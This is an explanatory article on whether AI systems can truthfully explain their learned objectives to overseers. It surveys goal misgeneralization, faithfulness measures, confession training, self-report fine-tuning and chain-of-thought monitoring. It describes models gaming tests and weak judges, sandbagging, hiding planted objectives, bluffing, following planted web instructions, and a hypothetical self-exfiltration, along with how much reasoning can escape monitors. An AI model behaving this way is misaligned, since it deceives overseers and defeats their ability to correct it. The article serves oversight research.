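# Whether AI systems can explain their objectives to their creators, and why this matters for oversight

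## What it means for an AI system to explain its objectives

An AI system explains its objectives when it gives the people responsible for it a true and understandable account of what it is trying to do and why. A few programs of the 1970s could do this within their small domains. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, also answer fluently when asked what they are trying to do. It is harder to tell whether their answers are true, because nobody wrote objectives into the models explicitly. Developers train a model and then have to find out what it tends to do.

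Whether an AI system can explain its objectives matters for oversight. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties. An overseer who knew a system's objectives could predict its behaviour in situations where nobody had tested it. Believing a false explanation would probably leave the overseer worse off than having none.

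### Training objective, instructions, learned objective

People use "objective" to mean several things, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The training objective is the developer-written score that training pushes a model to raise. The instructions are what an operator or user tells the trained model to do. The learned objective is what the trained model tends to bring about.

The developers of a hypothetical coding assistant scored it on how many automated tests its code passed. A user now instructs it to fix a bug in a payments page. Over thousands of such requests, the model might tend to produce working software, or it might tend to get tests to pass by the shortest route. Usually nobody could tell the difference. It shows when the bug is hard and the test file is easy to edit, because a model with the second tendency might change the tests instead of fixing the bug.

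Developers already know the training objective because they wrote it, and any competent model can repeat the instructions in its input. Developers learn nothing new when a model recites either. They are unsure of the learned objective, so that is the one worth explaining. A hidden objective is one that a model pursues but does not disclose. Researchers often give a model one deliberately to test whether their methods can find it.

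### Why conduct does not settle it

Watching what an AI system does is no substitute for an explanation of its objectives. The standard demonstration is by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), whose paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system acts in an environment and training adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers then placed the coin at random reachable spots, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end, still avoiding the hazards competently.

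So a reward for coins had produced an agent that went right. Langosco and colleagues call the first the intended objective and the second the behavioural objective, and their formal treatment shows how little the training levels could have revealed. Let τ be a record of play and R a candidate objective. An observer who starts with some prior probability for each candidate updates it by the usual rule:

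P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R)

If "get the coin" and "go right" make the same play equally likely on every training level, the P(τ | R) terms cancel when the observer compares the two objectives, and the odds between them don't change. Ten million more levels of the same kind would not change them either. The observer gets evidence about which objective the system has only from levels where the two lead to different moves.

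Success rates can also mislead, because an agent that ignores coins will run into some of them by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. *CoinRun* suggests that the small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the training coins across the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But developers would know to make these changes only if they had already considered that the agent might be learning to "go right" rather than "get the coin". Even in this simple game, the researchers had to run further experiments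 to rule out the possibility that the agent was heading for the tall wall at the end. There are many more candidate objectives for a system that writes code and answers email, and an honest account from the system could identify its actual objective even if nobody had thought to test for it.

### Programs that could read out their goals

The CoinRun agent had no language, so nobody could ask it to explain its objective. Two programs from fifty years earlier could answer such questions. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes one of them, SHRDLU, which moved toy blocks around a simulated table and discussed them in typed English. In the paper's sample dialogue, the user asks why SHRDLU picked up a green pyramid, then asks "why" after each reply. SHRDLU's successive answers are that it did so to get rid of the pyramid, to clean off a red cube,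 to put that cube on a large green one, to build a stack, and finally "because you asked me to".

SHRDLU produced these replies by looking them up in a record of its goals. To build the stack it had to move the cube, and to grasp the cube it first had to clear the cube's top, so each goal led to subgoals. For each larger goal, the program stored an event with a starting time, an ending time and a reason, which was the name of the nearest stored goal above it. If a goal came directly from a typed command, the program stored a special symbol as the reason and printed it as the words about having been asked. To answer each successive "why", it moved one step up this tree of goals. When the user asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, the program found no such event and replied that it could not explain a non-existent one.

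MYCIN, a program of the same decade that advised doctors on infections, kept its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program built a "history tree" during each consultation, with a node for every goal and the rules it had tried there. If MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program would then print the goal that the question served (finding the organism's category), three laboratory findings it already had, and the rule that led from these to a conclusion, with a certainty of 0.8. Typing WHY again moved up the tree to the next goal, the organism's identity. Typing HOW moved down to the evidence, which was sometimes just the doctor's own answer to an earlier question, cited by number (question 11, for example). The program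 translated its rules into English mechanically, using a template that its builders had written for each of the 60 basic elements in the rules.

These accounts were true because the program printed its explanation from the same structure that drove its behaviour. They were still incomplete. SHRDLU did not store its individual hand movements, and Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found larger gaps when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbade tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and blackens permanent teeth, but the program did not include that reason because the rule worked without it. MYCIN also could not justify taking up one hypothesis before another. Often the only cause was the order in which somebody had entered the rules.

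### Why a trained network has no such record

A neural network is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. A language model turns text into lists of numbers. Each layer combines the lists it receives according to its weights and passes the results on, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The lists passed between layers are called activations, and they are the model's internal state while it processes the text. They are unlabeled. A pattern in the activations may well correspond to a goal, but no programmer put it there or recorded its location, whereas Winograd did both with his reason slots.

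Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting its weights after each batch to make the right continuation slightly more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' requests. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Only the changed weights remain in the model afterwards; the score stays in the training program. The CoinRun agent, for example, never contained a statement that coins are worth 10 points. The points only determined how its weights changed. Developers can add descriptions of their aims to a language model's training text, and the model may learn to recite them well. But reciting an aim and pursuing it are separate learned behaviours,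 and training on one does not guarantee the other.

An AI system's objective may not even be found in a single place. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the component choosing moves had learned to substitute a direction for the coin, while the one estimating reward had substituted a location. An engineer who examined only the reward estimates would have described the agent's behavior wrongly.

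### Sources of an explanation, and tests for it

Without a stored record, overseers have three sources. They can ask the model for a self-report. They can read its chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring this text for intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go undetected. Or they can use an outside tool to interpret the model's activations. Taylor rates the chain of thought as the most informative of today's monitoring signals, and describes interpreting activations as a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Training models to be more forthcoming in their self-reports is mostly at an early stage.

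Whether an explanation makes sense is a poor test of whether it is accurate, though it is the first thing readers ask. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer, picking random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had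 nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

Language models are very good at sounding plausible. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its outputs, may work against faithful self-explanation. One possible reason is that raters can see whether an explanation reads well but usually cannot see whether it is true. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, go further and argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process ran. Theirs is an opinion paper, but experiments can test the claim about access.

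An explanation can also mislead by omission, even if everything it cites is true. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation sound if every factor it cites influenced the answer, and complete if no uncited factor did. They illustrate this with earlier work in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. Given a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, the model picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the sexes but kept the ages and qualities the same, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and traits in about five cases out of six, and age in most, but never credited gender. For objectives, incompleteness is a greater worry than unsoundness, because a model could keep an objective hidden while saying only true things about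 itself.

The practical way to catch such omissions is to change one thing and look again. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a colleague's staying late as generous. Insert the word "secretly", and if the verdict flips, a faithful explanation has to mention the secrecy. Turning this idea into a score is harder than it sounds. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three established measures and show that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three are easy to state. Let s be the model's confidence in its verdict:

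- Sufficiency = s(whole text) − s(cited words alone). Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness = s(whole text) − s(text without the cited words). Higher is better.

A film review might contain both "dreadful" and "awful", either of which would be enough for a negative verdict. An explanation that cites only "dreadful" gets the best possible score on sufficiency, because that word alone sustains the verdict, and the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, because deleting it changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure must depend on the explanation's purpose. Every measure is a proxy because researchers can't observe the decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Years earlier, Jacovi and Goldberg had recommended that researchers treat faithfulness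 as a matter of degree, arguing that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found.

Most of these tests concern a single output, but a stated objective is a claim about how a system will act across many situations, including some that have not yet arisen. Researchers can test that claim by putting the system in a situation where the stated objective and its alternatives call for different actions, and seeing which action it takes. The CoinRun researchers tested their own guess about their system's objective this way.

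### What oversight would gain

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into three tasks: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents. In an audit, a true account of a model's objectives would help auditors predict what the model is likely to do in situations they didn't test. During monitoring, it would help an overseer decide whether an odd-looking step serves the assigned task or another goal. After an incident, it would help investigators tell whether the model made a mistake or competently pursued a wrong objective, since the two need different fixes.

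Researchers hold roughly five views on how to obtain such an account. Some think developers can train models to report their objectives truthfully. Some would rely on written reasoning, as long as it stays readable. Interpretability researchers hope to identify objectives from a model's internals, whatever the model reports. Others would build systems closer to SHRDLU, with objectives that people can read from the start. Sceptics hold that nobody should trust an account from a capable system unless somebody can check it. The disagreement is largely about facts. Self-reports reveal little if models have no objectives they can access, and written reasoning reveals little if some other process makes the decision. Developers can reward honesty only where they already know the right answer, and that honesty may not extend to an objective the model is hiding. People might also be unable to understand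 a true answer, which would be a problem for all of these views.

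## The view that models can be trained to report their objectives truthfully

Asking a model what it is trying to do takes little effort, and the answer comes in ordinary language, so a doctor can use it as easily as an engineer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents language models that explain themselves as successors to MYCIN. But MYCIN printed its explanations from a record of its goals, and language models, which lack such a record, give poor answers. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found almost no correlation (+0.04) between models' direct reports about themselves and their conduct, and the reports understated harmful behaviour. People who hold this view therefore propose training models to answer truthfully, much as developers already train them to answer helpfully.

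### The case for asking the model

In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li (2026) imagines a language model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. The user wants to know what led the model to that conclusion. Today a researcher would need specialised tools to find out, which mostly work on models far smaller than the ones companies deploy. Li would rather train the model so that the user can ask it. She calls a model introspective if its explanations of itself meet three conditions.

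Self-consistency means that the model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour or internal workings. If the diagnostic model favours whatever illness the user suggests, it should report that the suggestion is influencing it.

Causality means that the description and the behaviour change together. If developers retrain the model to ignore users' suggestions, its description should change too, without anybody teaching it the new one. Li would also like this to work in the other direction, so that a model trained to say it relies only on symptoms would start relying only on symptoms. She accepts that nobody may be able to enforce this for every kind of training. But some such condition is needed to exclude a model that has only learned to recite a description that happens to be true today.

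A model has privileged access if it can explain itself more accurately than a second model can explain it, even when the second model has the same resources and can see all of the first model's inputs and outputs. If the second model's explanations are equally accurate, an auditor might as well use those and avoid relying on the explanations of the model under suspicion.

Li expects models to have this advantage over outside explainers because a model has direct access to its own computations, while an outside explainer gets only the activations passed to it and must learn to translate them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found such an advantage, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found none.

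Li also describes practical difficulties with training models to introspect. Teaching a model to explain itself changes the model, so the explanations it is trained on may stop being true during training. Many explanations are also too easy to guess. Anyone can tell that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model can learn to give that explanation without introspecting. Li expects researchers to keep using tools that analyse a model's internals, partly to supply true explanations for this training.

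### Training on small admissions

Supplying true explanations is especially hard for objectives, because developers can't write the correct answer if they don't know what objective the model has learned. Self-report fine-tuning avoids this problem by training the model to say honestly whether its answers to factual questions were true. In *Spilling the Beans*, Chloe Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) generated 385 factual questions at high-school level and turned each into two short dialogues, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. None of the 770 dialogues mentions a hidden objective. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so the model learned to make occasional mistakes as well as to admit them.

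They then gave the model four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. It booked travel for conference visitors, planned a day trip, and twice acted as a tutor. Its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, contained a hidden objective and an order to keep it confidential. The travel agent, for example, had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and the day-trip planner had to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. In control runs the model had no hidden objective. Afterwards the researchers asked the model to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals beyond helping the user and a statement that it did not.

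They scored the answers with a measure called F1. Precision is the share of the model's admissions that were true, and recall is the share of runs with a hidden objective in which it admitted to having one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective, so its recall and F1 score were both 0. The fine-tuned model's F1 score averaged 0.98, and it made false admissions in at most 1% of control runs.

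The researchers split each objective into three details and counted a detail as disclosed only if it came up in at least half of ten interrogations. The fine-tuned model disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model disclosed none. In a sample dialogue in the 2026 conference version, the interrogator asks the model to complete the sentence "My secret objective is", and it replies that the aim is to increase traffic to a particular website. On three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story to tell if questioned did not reduce what it disclosed.

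Chloe Li and colleagues varied the training to find out why learning to admit schoolbook errors led a model to disclose secret instructions. When they trained the model only to admit mistakes that they had written into the dialogue, and not to produce mistakes itself, it later disclosed none of the details of its secret instructions. They also made a training set from very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Most of the effect disappeared when the admissions in this set followed the facts and contradicted the model's beliefs, but much of it returned when they followed the model's mistaken beliefs. The training therefore seems to work by teaching the model to report what it believes, which is what an auditor would want. To train a model this way, developers need to know what it believes as well as what is true.

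The fine-tuned model also became less obedient to its system prompt. In a separate test where the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, it followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. The order to keep the objective secret was in the system prompt, so some of the admissions may have been disobedience. Chloe Li and colleagues think this probably contributed but was not the main cause. They also acknowledge that an instruction to keep an objective secret may be a fairly weak incentive to hide it.

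A larger limitation for oversight is that the hidden objectives were instructions the model could read in its prompt, rather than objectives it had learned. The F1 score measured whether the model reported being given such an instruction, regardless of whether it had followed it.

### Objectives that came from training

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to get models to report behaviours they had acquired in training. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one language model, planting a known behaviour in each. For instance, one copy played down fire risks, and another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any copy, to make each copy describe its planted behaviour.

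Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with concerning behaviours whose makers had also trained them not to confess. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Very small adapters also worked to some extent. In a smaller model, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. They conclude that the models already had the information and that the adapter only got them to report it.

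The adapter did worse at revealing an objective behind many behaviours. One test model had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, the automated scorer used in reinforcement learning, and to hide that it was doing so. With the adapter, it described 16 of its 52 known behaviours, up from 2 without it. But it never stated the objective behind all of them, which was to get high scores from the reward model. This may partly be because the researchers had trained the adapter to report only one behaviour per model. The adapter also tended to make models claim some of the behaviours used in its training when they had none of them.

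### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty during reinforcement learning. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to produce a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and objectives that its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a coding test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating, and can earn a further reward by admitting it.

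There is evidence that honesty needs its own reward. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding it only for correct solutions. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. When they didn't admit a failure, they either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. Tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers during training could change the admission rate from 19% to 85%.

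The same training could also discourage admissions directly. A model admits failure only when it has failed, so penalizing the failed attempt also penalizes the words admitting it. In a small pilot, Feng and colleagues found that models admitted failure more often when those words were exempt from the penalty, though this did not explain the variation between versions. In another test, they trained models to open with a fixed polite phrase. When there was no rule about when to use the phrase, versions used it anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined its use, 19 of 20 versions followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

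OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to confess, then tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, counting those in which it behaved well. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its misbehaviour. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that in some hacking tests the model confessed to nearly 90% of its violations.

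OpenAI also tested whether confessions would stay honest if the judge was easy to fool. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its real length, and the judge often accepted this. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but the model did not learn to deceive it in them. As training went on, a stronger evaluator rated the main answers lower, while the model came to confess to nearly all of its violations.

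### When honesty pays

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up from OpenAI, explain this result by arguing that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. A simplified calculation shows when that holds. Suppose that a model has cheated and that its confession earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. The judge accepts every true admission, and catches a false denial with probability p:

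- Expected reward for admitting = 1
- Expected reward for denying = 1 − p
- Advantage of admitting = p

If the judge catches half of all false denials, denying earns half as much as admitting, and training pushes the model strongly towards honesty. If the judge catches one in fifty, denying earns 98% as much as admitting, and the push is very weak. The push disappears as the share caught approaches zero. A hidden objective that leaves no trace in the model's answers would be close to that case.

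In practice the judge may also reject some true admissions. If it accepts them with probability q, honesty has the higher expected reward only when q is greater than 1 − p. Barak and colleagues give the example of a hard coding problem on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the scorer, so training favours the hack. Even if denying the hack would also fool the confession judge half the time, admitting it is the better policy as long as the judge can verify the admission more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can show exactly how it hacked the test. When cheating is hard to detect, wrongly rejecting even a small share of true admissions can make lying the better policy. If the judge catches only 2% of false denials and wrongly rejects 5% of true admissions, lying has an expected reward of 0.98 and honesty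 0.95.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar calculation on small models. In one experiment they asked a model whether a program was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a reward b, because the scorer did not check it. The answer "buggy" earned a reward r, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. If the model finds such an input with probability s, it should go on reporting bugs when:

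s × r > b

One of their models started with a success rate of 73.5%, so by this rule r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Across seven setups involving programs, logic problems and school mathematics, no run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing. Runs below it tended to end in bluffing, although some just below it recovered because the model's success rate improved in time.

Developers can't solve the problem simply by increasing the reward for the honest answer. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the reward at three times the threshold, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy. Rewarding confessions too heavily might similarly teach a model to confess to things it had not done.

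### What a confession leaves out

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to name the instruction it had broken, while the untrained model more often reported being unsure.

On one evaluation, however, training seemed to make the confessions worse. The evaluation tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The trained model admitted to giving wrong answers, but often did not explain that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline. But they are serious failures for an overseer who wants to know the model's objective, because the confessions leave out the reason for the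 wrong answers.

The format of a confession makes such omissions likely. The "objectives" it lists are the requirements the answer was supposed to meet, so the model compares its answer with its instructions and does not have to describe its learned objective. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to whatever developers ask about, but not to problems they did not know to ask about. They expect written reasoning to be better at revealing such problems. In their early comparison, monitors that read confessions often did worse than monitors that read the written reasoning, though some tests measured the influence of hints or biases, which confessions are less suited to revealing than misconduct.

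Confessions have some practical advantages over written reasoning. They worked even when the model produced no written reasoning, so they could remain useful if future models reason in ways that people can't read. The confession judge also doesn't need to know the right answer, so OpenAI could add confessions to all of its reinforcement learning. This would help prevent models from learning to be honest only in obvious honesty tests.

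Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool while they were misbehaving, rather than confess afterward. This cut GPT-4.1's rate of successful undetected attacks from 56% to 6%.

### Failing to admit and failing to know

A model may give a false account of its objective because it is withholding the truth or because it does not know it. Training for honesty addresses only the first problem. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. This is reassuring about deception, but it also means that a stronger reward for honesty would probably not have caught most of those cases. Chloe Li and colleagues similarly warn that a model trained on examples of behaviour might learn to pursue an objective without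 being able to put it into words. A coding assistant that tends to get tests to pass by the shortest route might sincerely report that it is trying to write working software.

There is also evidence that models sometimes have the information but do not report it. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments on logic problems, the model learned to give the bluffing answer almost every time. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's activations before this training, could still read the correct answer from its activations afterwards. In such cases, a better reward or an adapter might restore honest reports.

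If a model lacks information about its own objectives, pressure to disclose them could lead it to confabulate, giving a sincere-sounding account that isn't based on knowledge. When a model denies having a hidden objective, an auditor can't tell from the denial alone whether it has none, is concealing one, or has one it can't describe.

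## The view that a model's written reasoning shows what it is trying to do

An auditor who can't rely on a model's answers about itself can instead read its chain of thought, the text it wrote while working. About forty researchers, including staff of the rival companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, argued for this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in July 2025. They want an automated monitor, usually another language model, to read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the response or look more closely. They also hope the text will give some insight into models' goals.

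Proponents of this view give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. On hard tasks, a model has to write down intermediate results because it can't reach the answer otherwise. On easier tasks, it doesn't need to write out its reasoning but tends to do so anyway.

### Text that comes before the action

A model writes its chain of thought before it acts, and the action depends partly on that text, whereas it composes a self-report afterwards, in reply to a questioner. This dependence is especially strong in reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so training favours whatever reasoning helps to produce a good one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* compares the reasoning text to activations in this respect. Since nobody scores the reasoning directly,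 it may include things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. The view is weaker for older chatbots that users told to "think step by step", because their reasoning was part of the answer and so was also trained to look helpful and harmless.

In a small comparison in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked a model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and the model wrote new reasoning before replying. Monitors that could read the new reasoning improved more at detecting what the model had done than monitors that saw only the reply. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in their answers but happen to reveal more in their reasoning. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that questioning a model is useful partly because it produces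 more reasoning to read.

### Why hard problems have to go through the text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes activations up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use results from the layers below it, at the current token and at earlier ones. Results from a late layer can reach an early one only through the output token, which the model adds to the text and reads in again at the bottom of the stack. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the model can therefore do only a limited number of steps before it has to write something down.

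Suppose that a model has four layers and that each can square one number. The task is to start with 3 and square it ten times, keeping only the last three digits each time. The correct results are 9, 81, 561, 721, 841, 281, 961, 521, 441 and 481. When the model reaches its top layer it has only got to 721, so if it has to answer at once, it will be wrong. If it can write down 721 and read it back in, the next pass takes it to 521, and a third pass takes it to 481. For a task with n dependent steps and a model that can do d of them per pass, rounding up where necessary:

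- Passes needed = n / d
- Intermediate results written down = passes − 1

In this example, the model needs three passes and writes down two results, 721 and 521. Adding filler words would not help, because a chain of steps that runs only through activations is still limited to the same four layers. A reader could see and check both written results, but the other seven intermediate results would stay in the activations. A model with ten such layers would not need to write down any of them.

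Real layers don't each perform exactly one step, and a trained model may learn a shortcut that skips most of the calculation, but theorists have proved more general versions of the argument. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes how the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it may write. Assuming some standard conjectures, if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer still can't solve some basic problems, such as determining whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. In its experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks like repeated squaring,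 especially for models with few layers.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested whether small transformers need their written steps to solve problems that involve combining a long series of operations, much like tracking a ball under a row of cups as someone swaps them. Transformers that wrote out their steps solved these problems perfectly at every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. On these problems, the written steps were clearly part of the computation.

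*Ceiling of a Task* also points out that even if a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, the text need not be readable or faithful. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore needs a separate argument that people can understand the text. It argues that models learn language by predicting human writing, so they tend to use words as people do. It combines the two claims into the "externalized reasoning property", which states that on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. The first claim follows from the way transformers work, but whether the second holds depends on how developers train them.

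### How much can stay unwritten

The length of a model's longest hidden chain of steps matters because a monitor can't read anything within it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to measure this length. They break the model's computation into simple operations that each combine at most two numbers, then count the operations in the longest sequence that doesn't pass through anything readable. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because the numbers can be added in pairs.

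For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, they calculate an upper limit that depends on T, the number of tokens in the text:

Hidden depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

At 1,024 tokens, the longest possible hidden stretch is 11,522 operations. At 131,072 tokens, it is 11,662. So the model can write a text 128 times as long, with far more reasoning in it, while the limit grows by only about 1%. The limit applies to what the model could do unobserved, and doesn't measure how much of that capacity it uses.

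Other designs would remove the limit or raise it greatly. Some researchers have built models that reason by feeding their final activations straight back in, without turning them into words. A thousand steps of this latent reasoning would have about a thousand times the hidden depth of one step. Using a slightly different count, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that no openly available model with written reasoning has a hidden depth above 17,000 operations. Even fairly small latent-reasoning models would far exceed that figure. The depth of models with written reasoning has grown slowly in recent years, roughly in line with their number of layers.

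These measurements depend on a judgement about what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its hidden depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if people can't read what passes between the intermediate steps, but only 1.1 times if they can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing readability by checking whether somebody can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate steps alone. They acknowledge that readability has no clean definition yet.

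### Thinking aloud without having to

The working-memory argument is about calculations, but an overseer also wants to know their purpose. In the squaring example, the text would show two numbers but not why the model was squaring them. A motive is often short enough to fit into a single pass. A coding assistant that tends to get tests to pass by the shortest route may have to write down how it will change a complicated test file, but not necessarily that it prefers this to fixing the bug.

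The case for reading objectives from written reasoning depends a good deal on models' habit of thinking aloud. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives several examples. Models that exploited flaws in their scoring have written "Let's hack", and one that fell for instructions planted on a website wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Models that pretended to have goals their developers would approve of have often revealed the pretence in their reasoning, which could alert developers to a bad objective before the model acted on it.

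But the signatories don't consider the habit robust, and say it is unclear how many of these successes came from habit and how many from necessity. Habit and necessity may overlap for the most serious risks. A model that wanted to copy itself out of a company's computers unnoticed would probably have to plan many steps ahead, and it is hard to see how it could write out such a plan without revealing its purpose.

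*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that critics overstate how unfaithful written reasoning is because they mostly study tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. This objection would apply to many experiments in which models follow a planted hint and never mention it. The paper cites research suggesting that written reasoning is more faithful on harder tasks.

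### What reading the reasoning caught

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, tested monitoring on a model still in training. The model received partly finished programs and had to make all their tests pass. During training it found two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all the tasks, and the researchers had to fix the tasks by hand. They used GPT-4o, an older model, as the monitor. One version received only the model's actions, such as commands and code changes, and another also received the model's reasoning.

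The monitor that read the reasoning was far more effective. It caught nearly everything the other monitor caught, along with many cases of cheating that the other missed. In one example, the model wrote that it could define a function to skip all the tests, and then did so. OpenAI expects the advantage to grow as models take on more complex work. A reviewer might never find a deliberate bug in 10,000 lines of new code, but could easily notice a stated intention to plant one.

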